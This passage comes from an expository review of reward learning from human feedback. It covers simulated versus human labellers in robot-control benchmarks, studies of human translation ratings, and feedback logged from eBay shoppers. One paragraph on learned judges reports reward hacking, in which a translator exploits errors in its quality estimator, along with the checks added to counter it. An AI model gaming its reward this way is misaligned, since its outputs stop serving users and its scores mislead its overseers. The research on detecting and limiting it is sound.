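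The contractors also had detailed instructions. They had to judge the hopping robot first by how far its centre moved to the right and, if the clips were about equal, by how high it was. Before judging an Atari game, they had to play it for five minutes. Like the dog trainers, they knew the goal in advance, and the experiment shows that people can apply such a standard reliably enough to train an agent.

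Christiano and colleagues also taught behaviours for which no reward existed. The hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 choices, which took less than an hour. The researchers gave all the feedback for these behaviours themselves. Because there was no score for backflips, they could show the result only in videos.

### How PEBBLE saved labels

An untrained robot mostly twitches, so a person can't teach it much by comparing two clips. PEBBLE, a method that Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel published in 2021, therefore lets the robot practise before anyone compares clips. The robot earns a reward during this practice for reaching unfamiliar states, so the first clips show varied movements.

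PEBBLE also makes more use of each answer. As Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) explain in *B-Pref*, the 2017 method learned only from new experience, partly because the rewards attached to old experience go out of date as the reward model changes. PEBBLE stores the robot's past steps and recalculates all their rewards whenever the reward model changes. If the old model gave a kick 0.8 and the new one gives it 0.2, the robot can learn from the kick again with the corrected value, without repeating it.

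In later tests, PEBBLE outperformed an updated version of the 2017 method on most tasks, especially those with a robot arm. Both methods included the practice phase in these tests, so PEBBLE's advantage must have come from how it learned afterwards.

### Five departures from the perfect teacher

Lee and colleagues point out that earlier work, including PEBBLE, had relied on simulated teachers that never err. Their benchmark, B-Pref, adds five departures from perfect answers, one at a time:

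| Departure | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Random choice | Picks each clip with its Bradley–Terry probability, so close calls often go wrong |
| Short-sightedness | Gives each step 10% less weight than the step after it |
| Mistakes | Reverses 10% of its answers, however clear the choice |
| Skipped queries | Gives no answer if the true reward of both clips is below a threshold |
| Ties | Calls the clips equal if their true rewards are close |

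The experiments tested the two learning methods on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks. To allow comparison between tasks, the reward each agent earned was divided by the reward earned by an agent trained on the true reward, and success rates were used for the arm.

Both methods often performed poorly when the teacher gave wrong answers, either because it chose with some randomness or because it made mistakes. The randomized teacher usually gets clear cases right, but few cases are clear early in training. If the true rewards of two clips of clumsy behavior differ by 0.1, this teacher picks the better one only 52% of the time.

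On Quadruped, a difficult task with a four-legged robot, agents did better when the teacher skipped some queries and declared some ties than when it gave perfect answers. A likely reason is that a perfect teacher has to choose even when one clip is only slightly better. It gives the same answer as it would for a huge difference, and training then pushes the clips' predicted totals apart. A tie pulls the totals together, which is more accurate when the clips are nearly equal. The interface that Christiano's contractors used had buttons for skipping a query and for declaring a tie.

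Collecting more labels can make up for random mistakes, but B-Pref fixes the number of labels. A neural network trained on few labels can also overfit the wrong ones. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) reports that some existing methods lost up to 73% of their performance on certain datasets as the share of wrong labels rose from 0 to 20%. Its proposed method stayed stable over the same range by learning what the preferred clips have in common instead of fitting each choice separately.

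Short-sightedness is the only one of the five that systematically favours one kind of behaviour. In a clip of 50 steps, the last ten carry about two thirds of the weight, so a robot that stumbles but ends upright can rank above one that walks well but trips at the end. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, tested this bias and its reverse, an undue weight on the start of the clip, with a learner that received category labels instead of comparisons. Both biases lowered performance by about the same amount, perhaps because the clips had only 25 steps, too few for a difference to show. In the same tests, an error rate of 10% did little damage, while rates above 50% seriously reduced the quality of what the agent had learned before fine-tuning.

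Apart from short-sightedness, these tests leave out the systematic errors that are most dangerous according to theory, such as mistaking a confident-looking movement for a successful one. A programmer could add such an error to a simulated teacher, but would first need to know which errors people make.

People may not compare total rewards at all. Suppose a robot starts one clip upright and slowly sinks to its knees, and starts the other on the floor and gets up. The first clip may contain more reward, yet a person may prefer the second because the robot did well from a bad starting position. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) models such preferences using regret, which measures how far behaviour falls short of the best possible. In simulations, learning from preferences based on regret led to near-optimal behaviour more often than learning from preferences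 based on total reward, at every dataset size. However, the same model generated and interpreted the preferences in each case, so the result shows how informative such preferences would be if people gave them.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which people's beliefs about what an agent can do significantly affected their preferences, and simple interventions could change those beliefs. A simulated teacher that only adds up rewards has no such beliefs, so it gives the same answer whether the agent is a beginner or an expert.

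### When people replace the program

Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 45 works on learning from preferences published between 2012 and 2024. Fewer than half had tested their algorithms on people other than the authors, and PEBBLE and B-Pref were among those that had not. Only 41% of the studies that recruited people included non-experts. The review leaves out language models, where human labels are more common, so its figures apply mainly to games and robots.

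One exception is *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* by Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), which compares synthetic and human labels directly. They collected labels from a crowd for three tasks in which a simulated body had to stand, walk or run, and found that synthetic labels were a good substitute in some circumstances. Training only on pairs on which the human labellers largely agreed did not meaningfully improve the agents. This is some evidence against the view that disagreement is just noise to filter out, though it might also mean that discarding the disputed pairs removed as much information as noise.

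#### A 30% disagreement

Hussonnois and colleagues measured how often people and a simulated teacher program gave different labels. An agent moved around a circular room, and the labeller had to say which of four target regions a path led to, or mark it as irrelevant. The researchers did the human labelling themselves, giving 400 labels in about 20 minutes, and disagreed with the simulated teacher 30% of the time.

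Some of this disagreement comes from the simulated teacher, which labelled partly at random, so it is not a human error rate. More importantly, the simulated teacher rejected paths that ended just outside a target region, whereas the authors often found them acceptable. In such cases, the program's rule is a poor approximation of the person's goal. For example, someone who wants a robot to wait near the door may well be content with a spot a few centimetres outside the rectangle that a programmer drew.

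The agent learned similar skills from both teachers, which Hussonnois and colleagues take as a sign that their method tolerates noisy labels. But they judged the similarity by looking at plots of the paths, and their labellers knew the task and the method.

#### Sixteen people and a pole

Muslimani and Taylor developed SDP, a method that reduces the number of labels people need to give by starting with bad examples. The program records an agent moving at random, gives every step the lowest possible reward, and trains the reward model on these steps. The agent then practises briefly, so that people don't have to start by judging the same random movements. With simulated teachers, adding SDP to four existing methods significantly improved learning in 23 of 36 experiments and never significantly harmed it.

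Sixteen people then compared clips of an agent that had to swing up a pole and balance it. Seven worked on a simple pendulum, with 40 comparisons per method, and twelve worked on a pole attached to a moving cart, with 48 per method. Three did both. On each task, SDP significantly outperformed PEBBLE in either final performance or performance over the whole of training. On the cart task, SDP also performed about as well with people as with a simulated teacher.

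This supports the simulated results, but the conditions were favourable. Muslimani and Taylor chose tasks that an agent can learn from few comparisons, and told participants what good behaviour looked like, including which of two failing poles to prefer. Twelve of the sixteen participants had a background in AI or machine learning.

Muslimani and Taylor also found no significant differences between groups of participants, which they see as encouraging for use by non-experts. But the groups were too small to show that background makes no difference. On the pendulum task, agents trained by people with a computer science background scored 642 on average, and those trained by the others scored 328. With seven people, even this gap wasn't significant (p = 0.23).

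#### Eight people and their own scales

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, asked eight people to rate clips one at a time. One task used a hopping robot, and the other used a robot arm that reaches for a target. Each participant did one or both tasks, gave 100 ratings per task, and chose how many grades to use.

The human raters chose between 4 and 12 grades, and some used a grade for only one clip. They also often gave different ratings to clips with similar true rewards, which a simulated teacher that sorts clips by reward doesn't do. Despite this, Kharyal and colleagues found only a small gap between agents trained on human ratings and agents trained on simulated ones.

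The method helps to explain why. The program takes one clip from each grade, ranks the clips by the total reward the model predicts, and penalises the model for the difference between a clip's rank and its grade. If the grades are 1, 2 and 0 and the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the penalty is

((0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²) / 3 ≈ 0.67

Only the order of the grades matters, not whether someone's "good" is slightly or vastly better than her "fair". An older rating method, which fits each grade to a fixed range of predicted rewards, did significantly worse with the same human ratings.

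The researchers also trained separate reward models for each participant, so a person with 4 grades and a person with 12 never contributed to the same model. The study therefore doesn't test what happens when a company pools ratings from people who use the scale differently.

### What simulated teachers are good for

The case for simulated teachers is mainly practical. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues want more research with people, but still think synthetic feedback should be a core part of any evaluation (*On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*). It allows many cheap experiments and treats every method alike. Christiano's group ran each synthetic experiment three or five times, but ran each task only once with people. Muslimani and Taylor tested 36 combinations of method and task with a simulated teacher, but only two tasks with sixteen volunteers.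 A simulated teacher also lets researchers change one thing at a time, which is how B-Pref separated the effect of mistakes from that of ties. After comparing synthetic labels with the crowd's, Metcalf and colleagues conclude that synthetic labels are justified for developing methods and for testing which of their parts matter.

That conclusion seems right for choosing between algorithms. SDP beat PEBBLE with both simulated and human teachers, and Kharyal and colleagues' ranking method beat the older rating method with both as well. But these are only two cases, and in each the winning method's developers ran the test on tasks they had selected.

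Simulated teachers are much less useful for predicting how well a method will work with its eventual users. They don't get tired or distracted, misunderstand the instructions, take a minute to answer, or press the same key repeatedly to get through the session, which survey researchers call straightlining. Only experiments with real people can show whether two-second clips are long enough, whether people need a "can't tell" button, and how to word the instructions. The results on Qbert and Ant suggest that such details can determine whether an agent learns a task.

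Most of these studies still measure success by the known reward, even when people replace the program as teacher. When participants in the rating study gave different grades to clips with similar rewards, Kharyal and colleagues took this as a sign that people care about things the reward leaves out. If so, an agent that learned those things would not score higher on the test for doing so, and might score lower. A small gap between human and simulated ratings then means that people conveyed the programmer's goal almost as well as the program did, but it doesn't show how well the agent learned people's own goals.

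This matters most where users' preferences really differ. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose grouping users with similar preferences and training one policy for each group, for devices such as exoskeletons. They tested the idea on four simulated walking and running bodies, with artificial noise in the preference labels. Someone wearing an exoskeleton may judge a step by whether it hurts, which a clip of a simulated leg can't show.

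## A controlled study of learning to translate from human ratings

When an agent learns about as much from people as from a program that never errs, either people's mistakes do little harm or both teachers gave so few labels that the mistakes hardly mattered. To tell which, a researcher has to vary the errors and the number of labels separately, as Kreutzer and colleagues did in their 2018 study of translation ratings. They collected human judgements of 800 translations, computed exact scores for the same 800, and also trained a system that received a computed score for every translation it tried.

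They suspected that unreliable ratings had caused the disappointing results at eBay, so they began by measuring how far people agree about a translation.

### Ratings against comparisons

The sentences came from TED talks, which two systems had translated from German into English. One system had been trained on general texts, and the other had further training on TED talks. The researchers picked 400 sentences for which the two translations were about equally long but differed widely in their overlap with a human translation. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations one at a time, from 1 ("very bad") to 5 ("very good"). Fourteen students compared the two translations of each sentence. All the students were fluent in both languages and saw the German original, but not the human translation. The researchers showed a quarter of the material twice to test whether each student's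 judgments were consistent.

The measure of agreement was Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would give.

| | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, raw answers | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Everyone, standardised | 0.28 | – |
| Without the most disputed items | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Only the most self-consistent raters | 0.51 (8 of 16 people) | 0.39 (5 of 14 people) |
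| Agreement with oneself | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Raw agreement between raters was low and nearly the same for ratings and comparisons. Standardising the scores to correct for how strict each rater is raised agreement on the ratings, and comparisons have no equivalent correction. Even with this correction, agreement did not differ significantly between the two tasks. Raters contradicted themselves less when comparing, but with so few participants that difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.16).

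Whether ratings or comparisons look more reliable depends on which data the researcher excludes. Ratings look more reliable after excluding people who contradict themselves, while comparisons look slightly more reliable after excluding items that people disagree on. The cut-off for excluding people also differed, at 0.49 for ratings and 0.66 for comparisons.

Later summaries overstate what the filtered figures show. In his Heidelberg University post, Riezler mentions the filtering but still reports that ratings were more reliable, "contrary to common belief". In their 2020 overview, Kreutzer and colleagues cite 0.51 for ratings against 0.39 for comparisons and reject the claim that comparisons are easier to judge. They also attribute the 0.39 to removing disputed translations, although the original study got it by removing raters. The original data support only the weaker claim that comparisons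 were no more reliable than ratings. The students found comparing slightly easier, scoring it 5.69 on a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy), against 4.8 for rating.

Some of the disagreement among raters had little to do with carelessness. Everyone preferred a translation with "multicellular communities" to one with "multi-tent communities". But they split almost evenly between two translations that barely differed, one saying that some savings plans offered people "something between" two to 59 funds and the other "anything between". One of the most disputed items in the rating task was a translation that rendered the first of two sentences correctly and left out the second. Perhaps some students gave it credit for the correct sentence while others marked it down for the omission.

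### What the reward models learned

The researchers then trained a reward model on each set of judgements. Each model takes a German sentence and its English translation and outputs a single number. For the ratings, they standardised each person's scores, averaged them across raters, and trained the model to predict the average. For the comparisons, they used the Bradley–Terry model and the share of raters who preferred each translation.

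Each network was tested on how well its ranking of 1,314 other translations matched a ranking by edit distance, the amount of change needed to turn a translation into the human reference. Better translations need fewer edits, so a perfect network would have a rank correlation of −1 with edit distance.

| Source of the training labels | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Computed scores | −0.26 | −0.13 |
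| People | −0.22 | −0.13 |
| Only the most self-consistent people | −0.23 | −0.13 |

These correlations are weak. At −0.22, the network's ranking accounts for about 5% of the variation in the ranking by edit distance. The test also favours the computed scores, because they too measure closeness to a human reference. A network that learned from raters to value good translations that differ from the reference would do worse on this test.

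The networks did worse with comparisons even when a program supplied them, so the raters' mistakes are probably not the main reason. But the program's preferences were rather weak. It turned a gap of 0.1 between two scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, into a preference of 52.5% to 47.5%. Kreutzer and colleagues suspect that the networks overfitted the few examples they had. The 800 translations make only 400 pairs. Another possible reason is that the test ranks translations of different sentences in one list, but both translations in a pair belong to the same German sentence, so the network never learns how translations of different sentences compare.

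### From 800 judgements to a better translator

The researchers wanted to improve a translation system that had learned from 5.9 million sentence pairs of general text. On TED talks it scored 27.0 BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of the overlap with human translations. Ordinary supervised training on human translations of the talks could have raised this score by up to 7 points. The researchers wanted to know how much of that gain the system could get from rewards.

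When it used a reward model, the program sampled five translations of a German sentence, scored them with the reward model, subtracted the average of past rewards from each score, and adjusted each translation's probability accordingly. The alternative was to learn directly from the 800 scored translations, without generating new ones.

| What the translator learned from | Computed scores | Human judgements |
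|---|---|---|
| The 800 scores alone | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| A reward model trained on comparisons | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| A reward model trained on ratings | 28.2 | 28.1 |
| A score for every translation it tried | 32.5 | – |

Human error lowered the result by 0.1 point, from 28.2 to 28.1 (third row). Having only 800 scores lowered it by 4.3 points, from 32.5 to 28.2 (first column). By this calculation, scarcity explains about 98% of the gap between the human ratings and unlimited exact rewards. Even the 0.1 point may be due to chance, since repeated runs with computed scores differed by about that much. Keeping only the most self-consistent raters left the result at 28.1.

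The table is also stronger evidence for ratings over comparisons than the agreement figures are. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Translation*, Kreutzer's doctoral thesis (2020), concludes that ratings improved the translator more overall, and the difference between 28.1 and 27.8 was statistically significant. However, the result comes from one group of students, one pair of languages and one small network.

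### Why the raters' errors cost so little

Two features of the study made human error look cheaper than it would be in an ordinary translation service.

To keep the reward models from overfitting to the 800 rated examples, Kreutzer and colleagues added 90,000 translations of general text, which a program had scored against human references. Each training batch came from this extra material with a probability of 80%. The "human" and "computed" reward models therefore had most of their training in common, so they were unlikely to produce very different translators. The published results include no reward model trained on the 90,000 examples alone, so we can't tell how much of the 1.1-point gain came from the students' ratings. Riezler's post credits the gain to "only 800 cardinal user judgements" and doesn't mention the extra examples.

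Nor were there only 800 judgements. The public dataset, Heidelberg University's *HumanMT*, has a separate column for each of the 16 raters, and the reward model learned from their averages. If r is the reliability of one person's rating, the standard formula for the reliability of an average over k people is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r is the standardised agreement of 0.28, the average of 16 people's ratings has a reliability of about 0.86. On a website that collects only one rating per translation, the reliability would be 0.28.

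The 4.3 points attributed to scarcity are also a rough figure. The system with unlimited rewards learned from GLEU, a relative of BLEU, while the reward models learned from a version of BLEU for single sentences, so the two differed in more than the number of scores. A larger network might also have learned more from the same 800 ratings. BLEU would not measure anything the ratings taught the system beyond closeness to human references.

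### A simulation with plentiful but noisy ratings

A year earlier, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, had examined the opposite case, in which ratings are plentiful and each comes from a single noisy rater. Their systems translated TED talks from German and Chinese into English and received one score for each of about 165,000 sentences. A program computed the score from a reference and then distorted it in one of three ways:

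- Coarse scores. The program rounded the score to a few levels, as a star rating does. With six or more levels the systems lost nothing, and even a plain 0 or 1 still led to an improvement.
- Skewed scores. A harsh or a generous rater raises the score to some power. For most settings the systems kept at least 90% of the gain. With the harshest rater, who turns a score of 0.3 into 0.008, the Chinese system lost 35% of it.
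- Noisy scores. The program added random errors modelled on 7,200 translations that several crowd workers had judged. People disagreed most about middling translations. One that deserves 30 points out of 100 gets a score between about 11 and 49 two thirds of the time.

Noise reduced the gains the most. Noise with a fifth of the human variance caused no loss, but at the full human level the gain shrank by about 30%. The German system had gained 2.82 points of sentence-level BLEU with exact scores, so roughly 2 points remained.

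Nguyen and colleagues call their method robust, but the 2020 overview by Kreutzer and colleagues cites the same simulation to illustrate "how badly" translation systems cope with human-level noise. "Robust" seems closer, since the method kept 70% of the gain.

Averaging reconciles the 30% loss in the simulation with the rating study, where human error took away only 0.1 of a 1.2-point gain. If errors are independent, the average of 16 ratings has about 6% of the variance of a single rating, well inside the range that did no harm in the simulation. Five raters per translation would bring the variance down to the 20% mark. A company with one rating per translation should expect a loss closer to 30%, provided it has as many ratings as the simulated systems had.

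Results should be worse if real users tend to make the same mistakes as each other. In the simulation, the random errors depended only on how good a translation was, so two equally bad translations were equally likely to be scored too high. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that real errors probably depend on the sentence, as they would with fluent mistranslations. The systems had seen more than 95% of the rated sentences during their earlier supervised training, so they were mostly improving translations of familiar material. On unseen talks, exact scores produced smaller gains of 1.82 and 0.86 points of ordinary BLEU, and noise had a similar effect.

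### Does the reward matter at all?

All of these calculations assume that the translator improved because of its rewards. By 2018, reinforcement learning had produced some successes in translation. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, reported the best result up to then on a standard Chinese–English test. But *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, describes gains over strong systems as hard to get, and mentions a 2016 project in which BLEU scores rose but people did not judge the translations to be better.

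In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019), Choshen, Fox and colleagues trained a German–English system with BLEU-based rewards, and its score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every word, good or bad, the score rose almost as much, to 30.72.

They suspect the cause is what they call the peakiness effect, in which likely words tend to become likelier whatever their reward. Suppose a system translating "thick forest" gives "dicker" a probability of 90% and the correct "dichter" 10%. It learns by drawing a word and making it more likely in proportion to its reward. If the reward is always 1, nine draws in ten make "dicker" a little more likely. A draw of "dichter" pushes much harder in the other direction, so over many draws the changes cancel. But a translation system rarely meets the same context more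 than a handful of times, and in five draws there is a 59% chance that "dichter" never comes up and "dicker" only becomes likelier. The effect can raise BLEU by itself, because the system picks its most likely words more consistently.

For the same reason, a good word that the model initially ranks low may never get its reward. In simulations with a vocabulary of about 30,000 word pieces, Choshen and colleagues gave the right word a reward of 2, the other words the model initially favoured a reward of 1, and everything else 0. The right word reached the top within 100,000 steps only if it started in second place. It hardly rose in a million steps if it started below fourth. In their real translation system, the right word ranked fourth or lower in about half the cases where it was not already first.

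If this were the full explanation, human feedback could do little more than make a translation model's already likely outputs more likely. The rating study provides some evidence against that, because the same kind of training led to scores of 27.8, 28.1 or 32.5 depending on the reward. But the study had no run with a constant reward, so part of the smaller gains may not have depended on the ratings.

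Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) made the missing comparison in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. They further trained two German–English systems with BLEU-based rewards on TED talks. One had already been trained on TED talks, and the other only on general text.

| Training on TED talks | System that knew TED talks | System that knew general text |
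|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1 | 20.4 |
| Constant reward | 34.1 | 20.4 |
| BLEU as reward | 34.2 | 22.6 |
| BLEU minus the average reward | 34.4 | 24.5 |
| BLEU, five translations at a time | 34.7 | 27.1 |
| Human translations | – | 29.4 |

The first system had little left to learn, so the choice of reward made hardly any difference. This probably explains the result of Choshen and colleagues, who had also drawn their training sentences from data their system had already seen. The second system had a lot to learn, and only an informative reward helped it. With five translations at a time, it made about three quarters of the progress that human translations would have allowed. Training it on its own output without any reward added at most 0.1 point.

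Subtracting the average reward, which lets a system move away from poor translations, raised the score by almost 2 points here. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also showed that correct words can move up from low ranks if the system explores more.

So the warning applies to a system that gets feedback on what it already does well, but not to one that has to adapt to a new kind of text, as in the rating study. Both sides agree that the system needs a good starting point. Kiegeland and Kreutzer concede that all their methods would fail with an untrained system, since it would never produce a translation that earned a reward. They also computed their rewards from reference translations, so their experiment shows that a system can learn from numerical scores, but not that people give the right scores.

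### Learned judges since 2025

Large language models are now used for translation, and they are often trained with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several translations of the same sentence and rewards each according to how it compares with the others. GRPO therefore includes the subtraction that helped in 2021. It should also suit reward models that learn from comparisons, because they only have to rank translations of the same sentence.

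Scarcity is less of a problem if the reward model has already learned from large collections of judgements. In 2018, Kreutzer and colleagues noted that nobody had yet trained a translator directly on the output of quality estimation, an established technique for predicting how good a translation is without a reference translation. *Mending the Holes* (2026) does this, and needs only untranslated text in the source languages. However, the translator learns to exploit errors that the estimator misses, a problem known as reward hacking. The method therefore also checks that the output is in the right language and that its words correspond to words in the source. Kreutzer and colleagues had a similar worry, and deliberately limited their system's exploration so that it would not produce sentences unlike any that the reward model had seen.

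*RIVAL* (2025) reports that training became unstable when a learned preference was the only reward, possibly because a translator has so many possible outputs to explore. To address this, it added a second reward learned from BLEU scores. The 90,000 automatically scored examples in the 2018 study played a similar role, but they stabilized the reward model rather than the translator.

In some of this work, the judge learns its standards from another model. *HOMURA* (2026) trains its judge on reasoned assessments written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In its reasoning, the judge translates the output back into the source language and checks whether the core information is preserved and whether the translation is accurate and fluent. A translation that passes both checks scores 1, and any other scores 0. Such a judge can rate any number of translations, but more ratings won't remove its systematic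 errors.

*Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) gives people a larger role and uses reinforcement learning to train the quality estimator itself. The estimator has to produce a score, name the types of error and explain them. It earns partial credit for a score close to the human one and for error types that overlap with the correct ones. Annotators' short remarks about each translation serve as additional weak supervision. These remarks can name the mistake, which the 2018 reward model could not learn from an average of sixteen scores.

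Researchers still use computed scores where human reference translations exist. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) trains a model to reason before it translates legal texts, and rewards it with ChrF, a measure of how many short strings of letters a translation shares with the reference.

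## Evidence from the logs of deployed systems

The raters in the translation studies knew they were judging translations. People who use a translation service want to buy something or understand a message, and they give feedback in passing, if at all. A company can record this feedback for as long as the service runs, so its quantity might make up for its poor quality. In 2018 researchers tested this with data from eBay.

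### Five stars for a product title

On eBay's Spanish site, shoppers saw product titles machine-translated from English. If they moved the mouse over a title, the English original appeared with a request to rate the translation out of five stars. Kreutzer and colleagues analysed about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles. More than half of the titles had an average rating of five stars.

Three bilingual annotators then rated 1,000 of the titles again. Their average scores had no relation to the shoppers' scores (rank correlation −0.05). That doesn't prove the shoppers wrong, because the annotators barely agreed with one another either (Fleiss' kappa 0.12, on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha). This kind of kappa understates their agreement somewhat, because it treats a 4 and a 5 as no closer than a 1 and a 5. The task was also hard, since it isn't obvious what would count as a four-star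 translation of a title like "hall linvatec pro2070 powerpro ao drill synthes dhs & dcs attachment / warranty".

Three other annotators had the easier job of saying whether they agreed with a shopper's rating. They were more consistent (kappa 0.45), and the majority agreed with 42.3% of 2,000 ratings. They tended to agree with the high ratings and disagree with the low ones, which a learner needs to detect its mistakes.

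The shoppers may have been rating the photo, the product or the purchase, as with the bean seeds. Kreutzer and colleagues add that some may have rated maliciously, and that many original titles were only strings of keywords. The shoppers also had no explanation of what the stars meant, while the annotators were told to give five stars only to titles that were both complete and fluent, and four to a complete title with clumsy grammar. A shopper might as easily have given the clumsy title two stars for its style, or five because she could tell what was for sale.

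### Why the stars taught the system nothing

The researchers tried to improve a translation system that had not been trained on product titles. They first used the star ratings as rewards. They then used the ratings as a filter, keeping only the five-star translations and training the system on them as if people had written them.

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 28.38 |
| Stars as rewards | 28.19 |
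| The same stars, shuffled among the titles | 28.19 |
| Stars and a reward model | 28.41 |
| Only the five-star translations, as models to copy | 34.35 |
| A random selection of the same size, as models to copy | 34.16 |
| All logged translations, as models to copy | 34.47 |

Shuffling the stars made no difference, so the system had learned nothing from how the ratings were matched to titles. With scores computed from human translations instead of stars, the same two methods reached 30.19 without a reward model and 31.11 with one, so the learning methods weren't at fault. Shuffling those scores brought the result back down to 28.20.

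The shoppers' ratings gave the reward model little to learn from. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.12 with those ratings, compared with 0.88 when it learned to predict computed scores. It also greatly overrated translations with serious faults. The translation model learned to produce titles with higher predicted ratings, but their BLEU scores were no better.

Copying the logged translations raised the score by about six points, but shoppers' ratings contributed little to that gain. A random selection did almost as well as the five-star translations, and the whole log did slightly better than either. The translations came from eBay's production system, which evidently handled product titles better than the system in training did. Copying a better system is useful and needs no feedback, but a company that wants to improve its best system has nothing better to copy. In Kiegeland and Kreutzer's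 experiments, training a translator on its own output added at most 0.1 point.

### A reward from search queries

The researchers had more success using clicks from shoppers, who weren't asked to rate anything. When a shopper searched in Spanish, eBay translated the query into English, searched for products, and displayed their titles in Spanish. If the shopper clicked on a title, the system stored it with the query. The researchers removed pairs in which the query was the same in both languages or had almost nothing in common with the English title. This left 164,065 pairs, or 15% of the original collection.

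Each word in the translated title earns a reward of 1 if the shopper's query contained it, or something spelled much like it, and 0 otherwise. For example, one shopper searched for "candado bicicleta", a bicycle lock. The translated title contained "bicicleta" but used "cerradura", a door lock, instead of "candado". A translation with "candado" would earn a higher reward.

| Training | BLEU | Share of query words in the title |
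|---|---|---|
| None | 28.38 | 46.0% |
| Copying all logged translations | 34.39 | 63.2% |
| Copying, with the query reward | 34.52 | 68.1% |

Kreutzer and colleagues present this as a success for implicit feedback, with a gain of six BLEU points over the original system. Nearly all of that gain again comes from copying. The query reward added a statistically significant but tiny 0.13 point. It clearly changed the choice of words, and the new system used more of the shoppers' words than eBay's production system, which reached 65.3%. Because the system was rewarded for using those words, the second column is an easier test than the first.

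Kreutzer and colleagues also note that a system trained on this reward alone would learn to print only the query words, so they had to combine it with copying. The results were still uneven. In a title about make-up, the trained system correctly chose "brochas", the shoppers' word for brushes, but translated "foundation" as "fundación", which means a charitable organization.

The queries probably worked better than the star ratings because a shopper who types "candado" supplies a correct word, which is closer to a correction than to a rating. Her click only determined which title to compare with the query. Titles she saw and ignored never entered the data, so the system couldn't learn which translations discouraged clicks.

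### Systems that always show their best guess

With any log, the feedback concerns the outputs of the system that was running at the time. A company that wants to train a new system has to ask how users would have reacted to *its* outputs. Statisticians have a standard answer, called inverse propensity scoring, which weights each logged reward by how much more or less often the new system would have shown that output:

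estimated value = average of (reward × new probability / old probability)

Suppose a service has translated "thick forest" 100 times. It showed the faulty "dicker Wald" 90 times and "dichter Wald" 10 times, in line with its probabilities, and users' reactions amounted to rewards of 0.2 and 1. The average reward was 0.28. A new system would choose "dichter" 80% of the time. Its estimated value is

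(90 × 0.2 × 0.2/0.9 + 10 × 1 × 0.8/0.1) / 100 = (4 + 80) / 100 = 0.84

This equals the average reward the new system would receive, 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84. The ten showings of "dichter" each count eight times to make up for their rarity. If the old system had shown it only once in a hundred, that one reaction would count eighty times, and a single careless user could ruin the estimate.

The calculation works only if the old system sometimes showed outputs other than its most likely one. Commercial systems rarely do, since some customers would then get a translation that the system scores lower. *Response-Based and Counterfactual Learning for Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks in NLP*, a 2019 Heidelberg University post by the computational linguist Carolin Lawrence, gives this as the reason for deterministic logging, in which the system always shows its most likely output and records the reaction.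 That output then has an old probability of 1, and every other output has 0. In the example, the log would contain "dicker Wald" a hundred times, and the formula would give the new system a value of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, as if "dichter Wald" were worth nothing.

No formula can solve this in general, because the log would be the same whether users would have loved "dichter Wald" or hated it. Everitt's agent likewise observed the same rewards in two opposite worlds. In *Learning from Human Feedback*, Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) cite impossibility results for learning without exploration, from Langford, Strehl and Wortman's *Exploration Scavenging* (2008) and Strehl, Langford and Kakade's *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (2010).

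The second of these papers gives more reason for hope than that citation suggests. Strehl and colleagues present a method for learning from historical data even when nobody randomised the choices, and tested it on data from an online advertising company. Unrandomised data can still contain variety. For example, a company that replaces its system every few weeks will have shown different ads to similar visitors.

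Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, conjectured that the variety of inputs in language data can take the place of exploration. For example, a system that always translates "thick forest" as "dicker Wald" may translate "thick fog" as "dichter Nebel". If users approve of the second translation, the system can become more likely to use "dichter" for the forest too. Riezler cautions in his Heidelberg University post that this variety is a property of the data, so a learner can't increase it where it needs more.

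### Two outputs, rewarded 0.2 and 1.0

Learning from a deterministic log has a second problem, which occurs even when the log contains everything the learner needs. With all the old probabilities equal to 1, the formula shrinks to the average of reward × new probability. Take a log with one translation each of two sentences. The first earned a reward of 0.2 and the second a reward of 1.0, and the new system gives them probabilities p₁ and p₂. The plain objective is

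(0.2p₁ + 1.0p₂) / 2

Raising either probability raises this number, so training makes the poor translation more likely too. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, proved that the objective is highest when every rewarded output in the log has a probability of 1. The learner imitates the old system, including its mistakes, and the rewards affect only how fast it does so.

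A remedy comes from Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*. It divides by the sum of the probabilities instead of the number of outputs:

(0.2p₁ + 1.0p₂) / (p₁ + p₂)

The two translations belong to different sentences and wouldn't normally compete, but this division makes them compete.

| p₁ (reward 0.2) | p₂ (reward 1.0) | Plain | Self-normalised |
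|---|---|---|---|
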